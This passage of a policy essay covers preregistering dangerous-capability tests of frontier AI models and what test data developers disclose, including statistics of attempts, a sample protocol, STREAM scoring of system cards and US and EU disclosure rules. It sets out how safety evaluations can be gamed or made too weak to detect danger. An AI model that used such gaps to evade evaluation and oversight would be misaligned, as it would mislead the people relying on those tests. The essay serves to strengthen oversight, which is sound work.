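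Researchers who preregister a study can still run unplanned tests. They call planned tests confirmatory and unplanned ones exploratory, and report the two separately. An exploratory result may well be true, but it needs a new test, because someone who looks in many places will find a few striking patterns by luck.

### Too many analyses, too few attempts

Suppose a model isn't good enough to release, and each analysis of its results has a 5% chance of making it look good enough anyway. If a developer runs ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one false favourable result is:

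1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a developer runs ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of getting at least one such result is about 40%. Reporting only that result makes the risk look like 5%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower than 40%. A developer with a good reason to run all ten can list them in the protocol in advance and cut the chance of a falsely favourable result to 0.5% per analysis by demanding stronger evidence from each, which brings the total back to about 5%.

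Now suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is:

- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 for ten attempts
- 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05 for sixty attempts

A rule against selective reporting stops the developer in the first example, which got its favourable result by testing too much, but not the developer in the second, which could get one by testing too little. A developer could register ten attempts, make all ten and report them all, and still miss the danger more often than not. The protocol therefore has to set a minimum effort as well.

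The number of attempts a test needs depends on the lowest success rate that would still matter. Detecting a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many attempts. The quality of the attempts matters as much as their number. If poor prompts cut the model's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, sixty attempts would miss the ability 74% of the time.

Developers' own reports have counted attempts in different ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a set of tests in which hacking tasks counted as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, while self-improvement tasks often got a single attempt. For a model that solves each task in 5% of attempts, the first method would give a score of about 46% and the second 5%. Either method can be reasonable, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing both scores can report the score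 it prefers.

### A protocol for one test

The protocol below is for an imaginary hacking test. The developer wants to show that its new model succeeds at each of 20 dangerous tasks in fewer than 5% of attempts.

| What to fix | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights intended for release, identified by a digital fingerprint, with and without the safeguards customers will get | Testing a weaker model than the one on sale |
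| Tasks | 20 tasks from an outside body, none of them used in development | Picking tasks the model is known to fail |
| Elicitation budget | Two weeks' work by four specialists on separate practice tasks, using the best available tools, with a stated token limit | Weak prompts and tools |
| Attempts | 60 at every task | Stopping after a few failures |
| Exclusions | Drop and repeat an attempt only if the test software crashed, as judged by someone who can't see the score | Discarding inconvenient runs |
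| Analysis | The success rate for each task, with all 20 reported | Hiding one bad task in an average |
| Pass rule | A task passes if all 60 attempts fail. Otherwise, make 300 new attempts, and fail the model if seven or more succeed | Explaining away a bad result |
| Amendments | An outside reviewer approves each change and records the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen results | Quiet changes to the plan |

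The pass rule has two stages because a single success is weak evidence that the model is over the line. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts would succeed at least once in 60 attempts about a quarter of the time, but it would then almost always pass the second stage. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would still pass only about one time in twenty. For a task that could kill many people, a 5% line would be far too lenient, and the protocol would need a lower line and many more attempts.

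The protocol needs to define exclusions just as precisely. Otherwise, the developer may decide what to count once the trial is under way or over, as ICAR did with its rice sites.

The practice tasks have to be separate from the final ones, or the specialists will end up tuning their prompts to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a few tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave at most 30 for the final test, so a developer that wants a precise score has to start with a large set. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are also asked to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models.

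British crop trials offer a working precedent for handling amendments. The *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* procedures require the organiser to get APHA's authorisation for any action the protocol doesn't allow, and to record that action as non-compliance. In an emergency outside office hours, the organiser can act first and report afterwards.

A pass rule is harder to write when a developer combines several kinds of evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, includes an invented example. The developer would raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five things happened:

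- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testing shows a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel judges that the model needs stronger safeguards.

This rule is clear enough for an outsider to apply, but it has a gap. A model that raised novices' success by 80 points and alarmed every member of the panel would meet only two conditions, so its risk level would not change. Such a rule should also name results that are bad enough to raise the risk level on their own.

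### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has required registration for much longer than AI research has discussed it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs or dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome | Registered before publication |
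|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) | None |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) | All |

A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The later trials' secondary results give a reason to think registration mattered. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

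Even so, the study can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

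Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables had begun receiving funding before 2000, the year the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The researchers running those trials can't have registered there before starting, though they may have registered before knowing the results.

Two of the rival explanations for the fall in successes look weak. Tougher comparisons don't explain it, because the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain it either. Many early trials measured blood pressure or artery width, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But even among trials that counted such events, successes fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21, by a rough count from the tables.

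Psychologists took up preregistration after finding that many published results were not reproduced when the studies were repeated. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan, before there are any results. Vaccaro cites work by Scheel and colleagues (2021), among others, as early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

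We would expect that pattern if preregistration prevented selective reporting, but the choice of studies could also explain it. Researchers decide which projects to submit as registered reports, and they may prefer the format for risky ideas or for rechecking doubtful findings. Such studies would produce more null results even without preregistration.

### Late plans and undeclared changes

A plan offers much less protection if researchers register it late or depart from it without saying so. In *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, 93 of 125 medical trials (74%) were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before they started or within 30 days of starting. For the other quarter, a reader can't rule out that early data influenced the plan.

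*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered published trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The study groups the unregistered trials with those registered after researchers had begun collecting the main outcome. Subtracting the unregistered trials leaves 42 favourable results in 61 late-registered trials (69%), compared with 206 in 321 trials registered on time (64%). Favourable results were therefore only slightly more common in trials registered late than in those registered on time, but much more common in unregistered trials, although teams that skip registration may be less careful in other ways too.

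The comparison doesn't show how many changes went undeclared, because it compares one group of trials with another rather than each paper with its own plan. A trial could have been registered on time and still have switched its main outcome. A register of AI test protocols would therefore need someone to check each system card against its protocol, which takes far less time and computing power than rerunning the tests.

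### How AI researchers use it

AI research venues did not require preregistration in October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Some researchers have since used it anyway. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, followed a registered plan and has a section listing where it departed from that plan. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for generating content, fixed its test data, scoring and stopping rule in advance. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt in the record.

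The closest example to a safety test is a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest could use only the internet. The registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

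Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A developer could fairly call that a null result. But the trial also produced a result that could make an alarming headline. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Among all participants, the gap was smaller and not significant.

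Hong and colleagues named their main outcome in advance, so readers can see that neither side of the debate chose it to suit the data. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they labelled as unplanned. It suggests that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also shows that a well-planned test can still be inconclusive. There were only nine successes on the core tasks, so the main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore have been weak grounds for a release decision. The trial was not a release test, since the models were already available, but a developer could make the same mistake by registering a test that almost everyone fails.

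### Registering a test before the model exists

Unlike most AI researchers, a developer running a release test can write the protocol before the model is finished. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried a version of this to reduce p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. Under their scheme, researchers settle a procedure on current models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't tune their prompts to the model they test.

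Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to spot AI-written reviews among scientific reviews from 2020, presumably none of which were AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and they should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models and noted each case in which a set-up produced a false effect. On the next model, the false effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In the final part of the study, which they had preregistered, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

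Much of the 72.7% diary figure could come from chance results that didn't repeat. A set-up counted as producing a false effect if the model picked the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, and would fall short on the next try about 69% of the time. The review result is less affected, because a model that answered correctly would have labelled no reviews as AI-written.

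If a prompt that works on one model often fails on the next, a developer that fixes its exact prompts a year before a test of dangerous ability may get a low score only because those prompts don't suit the new model. It would be better to fix the elicitation budget and the method for finding good prompts, and leave the wording open until the specialists have practised on the new model.

### What developers commit to now

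Developers' safety frameworks already fix some things in advance, through promises that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". But a capability threshold can be too vague to serve as a pass rule, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking shows.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. Under that standard, a developer should state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered these conditions publicly or with a credible third party. None of the three reports stated the conditions specifically enough.

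OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to fixing their test protocols in advance. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally before testing, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither explained how it would reach a decision from a mixture of good and bad scores. Practice may have changed since. In 2026, OpenAI published numerical thresholds beside GPT-6 Astra's biology scores, but outsiders can't tell whether a threshold was set before the score when both appear on the same day. No developer seems to have published a full, dated protocol for a release test before running it, though one may have filed such a plan privately.

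Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers often weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence together, and that this judgement is hard to write down as a rule. They suggest that developers register which results would signal a higher risk than expected, without making the list binding. A developer that got those results and released the model anyway would at least have to explain why.

Government testers have had a similar aim. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the AI Security Institute changed its name in February 2025, describes the institute's plan to match each capability threshold with a set of tests and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. It also describes three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, and worrying results lead to deeper tests that take one to several weeks. A developer could register which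 results would trigger each tier, and so reserve the slow tests for the models that need them.

### Surprises and late changes

A protocol can cover only the dangers that someone has already thought of, and new models sometimes do things nobody expected. The usual solution is to fix a core set of tests and let testers explore freely beyond it. Ordinary research gives an unplanned finding less weight than a planned one, but in a safety test the weight should depend on what the finding shows. The developer should act at once if exploration reveals that a model can do something dangerous, but a reassuring discovery shouldn't cancel a failure in the core tests.

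Models also change during testing, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when OpenAI adjusted its refusals. The developer can register a rule for choosing the version to test instead of tying the protocol to one early version. It can also register a list of changes that require it to run the core again. Thomas and colleagues advise making such rules precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new model qualifies.

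But running the core again gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If it has a 5% chance each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten rounds of small changes and retests is about 40%, as in the first worked example. The *Aegix Pulse* team dealt with this by capping its modifications and not counting a test set as fresh evidence once anyone had seen it. A developer could do the same with a reserve of unused tasks. The cap should apply to attempts at passing, not to safety fixes, because a developer shouldn't leave a known fault unfixed to keep its statistics valid.

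### Keeping the test secret

If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the model's training data, or engineers may train the model to handle those particular questions. AISI, then the AI Safety Institute, wrote in an early account of its work that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

A developer can keep its test protocol secret and still show that it existed by a given date. Before testing, the developer publishes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. When it later releases the protocol, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text is the same.

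A hash proves when someone wrote a document, but not that it was the only one. A developer could hash ten protocols with ten different pass rules and reveal only the one that fits the results. To prevent that, a registrar would have to accept only one numbered protocol per test and list every entry, including those for tests the developer later abandoned.

Sealing also doesn't stop the developer from training for a test it wrote itself. For the most important tasks, an outside body would have to write the questions and withhold them until the developer had fixed the model's weights. The developer would still need to know the kind of ability under test, the minimum effort and the pass rule, none of which gives away the answers.

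### Going through the motions

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher can run everything first, register the version that worked, and run it again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make the problem worse, so a public plan is more necessary. The template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data and to describe their pilot tests. Researchers can lie about both, but a false statement on the record is riskier than saying nothing, especially in a company where dozens of people know what happened.

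An honest record of changes can also grow so long that nobody reads it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how AI models get ranked, logs 147 amendments to its own plan. Each has a verification record, and the paper keeps every negative result, which is admirable. But a developer with a log that long could hide a change to a pass rule among minor corrections, such as those to file names. The log would be more useful if it listed changes to the pass rule, the exclusions and the number of attempts separately, and marked those made after anyone had seen a score. A developer that changes a rule at that stage should publish the results under the old and new rules side by side.

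## Which test data must be disclosed for outsiders to check a result?

A registered protocol helps outsiders only if the developer also publishes enough about the test for them to compare it with the protocol. How much is enough depends on the claim. Anyone can check that a score is below a published threshold, but they would need far more information to check that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

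### Five levels of disclosure

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Whether the score is on the safe side of the threshold | Everything about how the developer got it |
| Method | Whether the test was demanding enough, and whether two scores are comparable | That the test ran as described |
| Results by task and attempt | The arithmetic, the margin of error, missing tasks, a bad task hidden in an average | That the developer scored each attempt correctly |
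| Full transcripts | Why the model failed, scoring mistakes, cheating | That the set is complete, and that better prompts would not have helped |
| Access to the model | Whether the result holds up in a repeat or a harder test | That customers get the same version |

Developers also choose which headline scores to show. Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks in launch announcements as a curated subset of what companies run internally, and 27 of the 139 releases they studied highlighted no benchmarks.

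An expert who reads a description of the method can notice that a test measures textbook knowledge when the danger lies in practical skill. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that this kind of review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Reviewers can catch those errors by reading transcripts, as METR's reviewers did with GPT-5.4's runs.

Outsiders with access to the model still need the other levels. Epoch AI could test o3, but without OpenAI's settings it could not explain why its score was so much lower than OpenAI's.

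### Checking one sentence

Here is an invented sentence of the kind that appears in system cards: "The model succeeded in 12% of attempts at our advanced hacking test, well below the 30% at which we would require stronger safeguards." To verify it, a reader would need to know:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and which safeguards were on
- how many tasks there were, who wrote them, and whether the developer left any out
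- how many attempts the model had at each task, with what tools and token limit
- how much work went into the prompts
- who or what scored the attempts, and whether anyone checked the scoring
- how many attempts ended in a refusal, a software crash or an exhausted token limit
- how human experts and earlier models did on the same tasks
- why the threshold is 30%, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the score
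- what other hacking tests the developer ran

Suppose a test has 25 tasks with ten attempts at each, and 30 of the 250 attempts succeed. Two very different sets of results could produce this 12% success rate.

| Results by task | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks solved every time, 22 never | 30 of 250 (12%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Fifteen tasks solved twice in ten attempts, ten never | 30 of 250 (12%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

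The sentence in the system card is true of both models, but an attacker who can keep trying would get much more out of the second.

The results by task also change the margin of error. If all 250 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.12 × 0.88/250), or about 2 percentage points. But in the first row, the model either always solves a task or never does, so nine of the ten attempts at each task add no information. The test is effectively a sample of 25 tasks, and the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/25), or about 6.5 points.

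Transcripts might weaken the claim further. If they showed that the model refused in 100 of the attempts and ran out of tokens in another 50, it would have succeeded in 30 of the remaining 100, exactly the threshold. That success rate may be too high, since the attempts that ran out of tokens were probably on harder tasks. But a reader who knew about the refusals would no longer describe the result as "well below" 30%.

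Even the transcripts would not show what a better harness could have achieved. For that, an outsider needs the model.

### A standard for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks for most of the items on this list. It draws on earlier proposals, including a checklist that a large machine-learning conference introduced in 2019, "model cards", and "Audit Cards", which record the resources evaluators had and who reviewed their work. It also draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

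STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people or other systems, and the interpretation. At most 23 apply to any one test because some apply only when people mark the answers, for example, and others only when a model does.

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For test size, the minimum is to state how many questions the model was given. A developer that used only part of a longer test must also give the full length and explain how it chose the part. This would reveal choices such as OpenAI's use of 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

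The report itself has to contain all the information needed to check a result. A developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because most readers won't look it up.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see its flaws. STREAM warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A total score could also mislead, because a developer could lose a point for hiding its elicitation methods and regain it by giving the number of questions.

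Version 1 covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological danger. According to the paper, extending it to hacking or self-improvement would be fairly easy, but trials with human volunteers and open-ended attempts to break safeguards would need further criteria.

### How three system cards scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three researchers then met to settle differences. They sent the scores to the companies for comment before finalising them.

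| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |
| Best practice across all three | Any | 16 of 23 |

The last row is encouraging because a developer could improve its disclosure a lot by copying what its rivals already publish. For example, all three reports covered versions of the same virology test, but only Google's gave margins of error, and it left out the human score that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

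No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, two of the things a reader would most want when a developer reports that a model failed. For one test of Opus 4, Anthropic described 33 private questions about biological weapons so generally that a reader couldn't tell whether they required simple facts or planning.

A missing detail can greatly affect how readers judge a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

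The question format also affected o3's results. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published the one it recommended. But a reader of the system card could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

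Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and all three researchers helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. The companies wrote their reports without having seen it, so the scores measure common practice at the time, not failure to follow a rule. Overall, Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish its safety framework. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card.

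The section does not mention attempts, results by task or transcripts. The invented sentence about hacking, with a line about who ran the test, might well count as a summary. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that reported 12% while knowing that the model had solved 60% of the tasks at least once, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

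Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed, and an investigator might later be able to read it. These rules don't help outsiders recover information that the developer never recorded, such as the number of attempts.

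New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The publication and redaction rules in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now match California's almost word for word.

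The New York text defines release as making a model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. Under that definition, a public "experimental" version like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would probably need its report on the first day, not three weeks later.

Both states also collect some information confidentially. Large developers must send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, and in New York to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same bodies, within 15 days in California and usually within 72 hours in New York. The public can't obtain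 the incident reports through either state's freedom-of-information law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains the Californian exemption.

Neither text requires developers to send officials the full results of their pre-release tests, so the regulator may know no more about those tests than an ordinary reader of the system card.

The penalties are modest. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's definition of a large developer starts at $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine could be no more than about 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

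New York's new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the state's fines, because the office could presumably require developers to disclose the number of attempts, or results by task, without a new law. In November 2026, registration had opened and the attorney general was still forming an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration covers matters such as ownership and contacts, not tests.

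Illinois has gone further in one respect, with a law signed in July that makes developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty begins in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor may see records that the public can't, but a developer could follow every reporting rule and still have run a weak test.

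The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker one for leaving out basic facts such as the number of attempts, which readers will need whatever the test.

### What the EU Code requires

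In the European Union, officials get most of the detail and the public gets a summary. Developers of the most advanced models must comply with the AI Act, and they can do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

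A developer that signs the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with people's.

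The developer has to add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any transcript that strongly influenced its view of a risk. Five is very few. If something went wrong in a share *q* of the transcripts, the chance that five random ones include an example is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵

Five randomly chosen transcripts have a 97% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects half of all transcripts, such as constant refusals. The chance falls to 41% for a fault in one transcript in ten, and to about 10% for one in fifty. Officials would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-fifty fault. They can ask for more than five, and the first five may at least help them judge when to do so. It would be safer for the AI Office to pick the samples itself from a numbered list, since it otherwise has to trust that the developer chose at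 random.

The developer may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The copy is due by the time the model goes on the market. But if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results. Officials could therefore first see those results about three weeks after customers get the model.

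The public sees much less. Under the Code's Measure 10.2 (full text on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), developers are to publish a summarised version of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose release would weaken their safeguards.

The Code has stronger requirements for outside testing than either American law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring qualified independent evaluators to assess the model, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators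 must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer has to explain its choice of evaluators, or justify having none, and describe the access and resources they had. Evaluators can also send that description directly to the AI Office, which would be useful if they thought their access was poor. The developer's own report includes any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

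| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Public gets | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Officials alone get | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | All relevant test results, methods and samples |
| Developer may redact | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents | From the public, commercial and safeguard details. From officials, only what national security law requires |
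| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far it happened | Required, with two exceptions |

### Three reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason to withhold test data is that it may help someone do harm. A transcript in which a model correctly plans part of a biological attack gives an attacker that part of the plan. Even a detailed score can alert an attacker to a method they had not considered. These risks justify withholding the content of dangerous questions and answers, but the number of questions, attempts and refusals would help an attacker very little.

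STREAM shows how much a developer can reveal safely, using an invented sample question about modifying a pathogen. It blacks out the pathogen, the genes and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the question calls for a detailed laboratory procedure rather than a fact, that its difficulty is about average for the test, and roughly how long a good answer is.

The second problem is that published questions can leak into a model's training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one sample question carries much less of this risk than publishing the whole set. Publishing results for each task carries almost none if the developer numbers the tasks instead of describing them.

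The third reason, trade secrets, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A developer that has found a better way to draw out a model's abilities may not want rivals to copy it. Under the American laws, the developer initially decides what it needs to redact. But a trade secret claim is much more plausible for the text of a prompt or the design of a harness than for the number of attempts or the tasks left out.

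Even when all three reasons for secrecy apply, a developer can usually publish some basic facts: the model's version and safeguards, the numbers of tasks and attempts, every exclusion with its reason, and the results for each numbered task. These facts would have let a reader distinguish the two models that both scored 12%. The quality of the elicitation is harder to establish from a published report, because the details that would prove it are often the ones the developer has the strongest reason to keep secret.

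### Confidential filing, delay and outside readers

Confidential filing gives the withheld details to officials who can act on them, but its value depends on how well they review the files. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that its existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. Even a well-staffed office might miss something that one of a thousand outside researchers would notice. Confidentiality also makes it hard for officials to explain to the public why they were satisfied.

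Delaying disclosure works well for test questions, because once a developer retires a test, it can publish the harmless questions and the transcripts without spoiling a test still in use. A delay doesn't help with details that stay dangerous. It also prevents outsiders from checking the results when the model is released. If a company releases a new model every ten weeks and publishes transcripts after six months, readers will be checking a model the company has already replaced twice. They would still learn whether the company's past reports were honest, which would help them decide whether to believe the next one.

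The remaining option is to let an outsider see the details and report on them. STREAM gives a developer credit for withheld information if the developer shares it with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest this for elicitation in particular, with the outsider publicly confirming that the developer followed good practice.

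Such a statement is more useful when it is specific. "We reviewed the methods and found them reasonable" gives a reader almost nothing to use. A better statement about the hacking test might read: "We saw all 250 transcripts. The model refused in 100 attempts. We tried two other harnesses on five of the tasks, and the success rate did not rise." This covers three items on the reader's list without revealing dangerous detail. The outsider must also be free to publish an unfavourable statement, so the redaction terms matter a great deal when assessors work inside AI companies.

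### Criticism that an honest tester can answer

Publishing more data gives critics more to misuse. Suppose a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, and its developer publishes separate comparisons for 40 tasks. If each comparison has a 5% chance of making the new model look significantly worse by luck, two will do so on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A critic could then report that task and leave out the other 39. Transcripts are even easier to misuse, because one sinister sentence from a million pages is enough for a headline.

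An honest developer that has published everything can point to its full results and the pass rule it fixed beforehand. It can also rerun the two suspicious tasks, and anyone can check the results. If it has published only an average, it has to ask people to take its word, just as a dishonest developer would. ICAR put itself in this position when it defended its choice of rice trial sites without listing the yields at the sites it left out.

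Secrecy may still appeal to a company because it can prevent criticism. Reed and colleagues chose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly because their reports were among the most detailed. Some other developers had published no report on their main model, or too little to score, so their poor disclosure appears in no table of scores. Similarly, OpenAI's public log of corrections to the GPT-6 Astra system card gives critics a dated list of mistakes, while a company that silently replaced the file would give them no such list.

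As long as disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most will take most of the criticism, which gives each of them a reason to publish a little less next time. Requiring every company to disclose the same minimum would remove much of that disadvantage. New York's office could try to write such a requirement under its new powers, starting with the numbers of tasks, attempts and exclusions.

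## Who should be able to stop a release?

A developer could set its test protocol in advance, publish every attempt, report that its model had crossed a capability threshold, and put the model on sale the same day. The disclosure laws in California and New York would make it describe the risk, and California could fine it for breaking its own published framework, but it would not need anyone's permission to release the model. An audit might not change this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) examines the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June. Under the bill, officials could have penalised a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but they would have had no clear way to penalise one that ignored the auditor's warnings.

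Seed markets have tried several answers to the question of who can refuse. The table sets them beside the nearest arrangement for AI.

| Who decides | Example in seeds | Nearest example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | A US university releasing its own varieties | Most frontier models |
| The developer, which must publish its reasons | Vegetables in the EU, loosely | Models covered by California's law |
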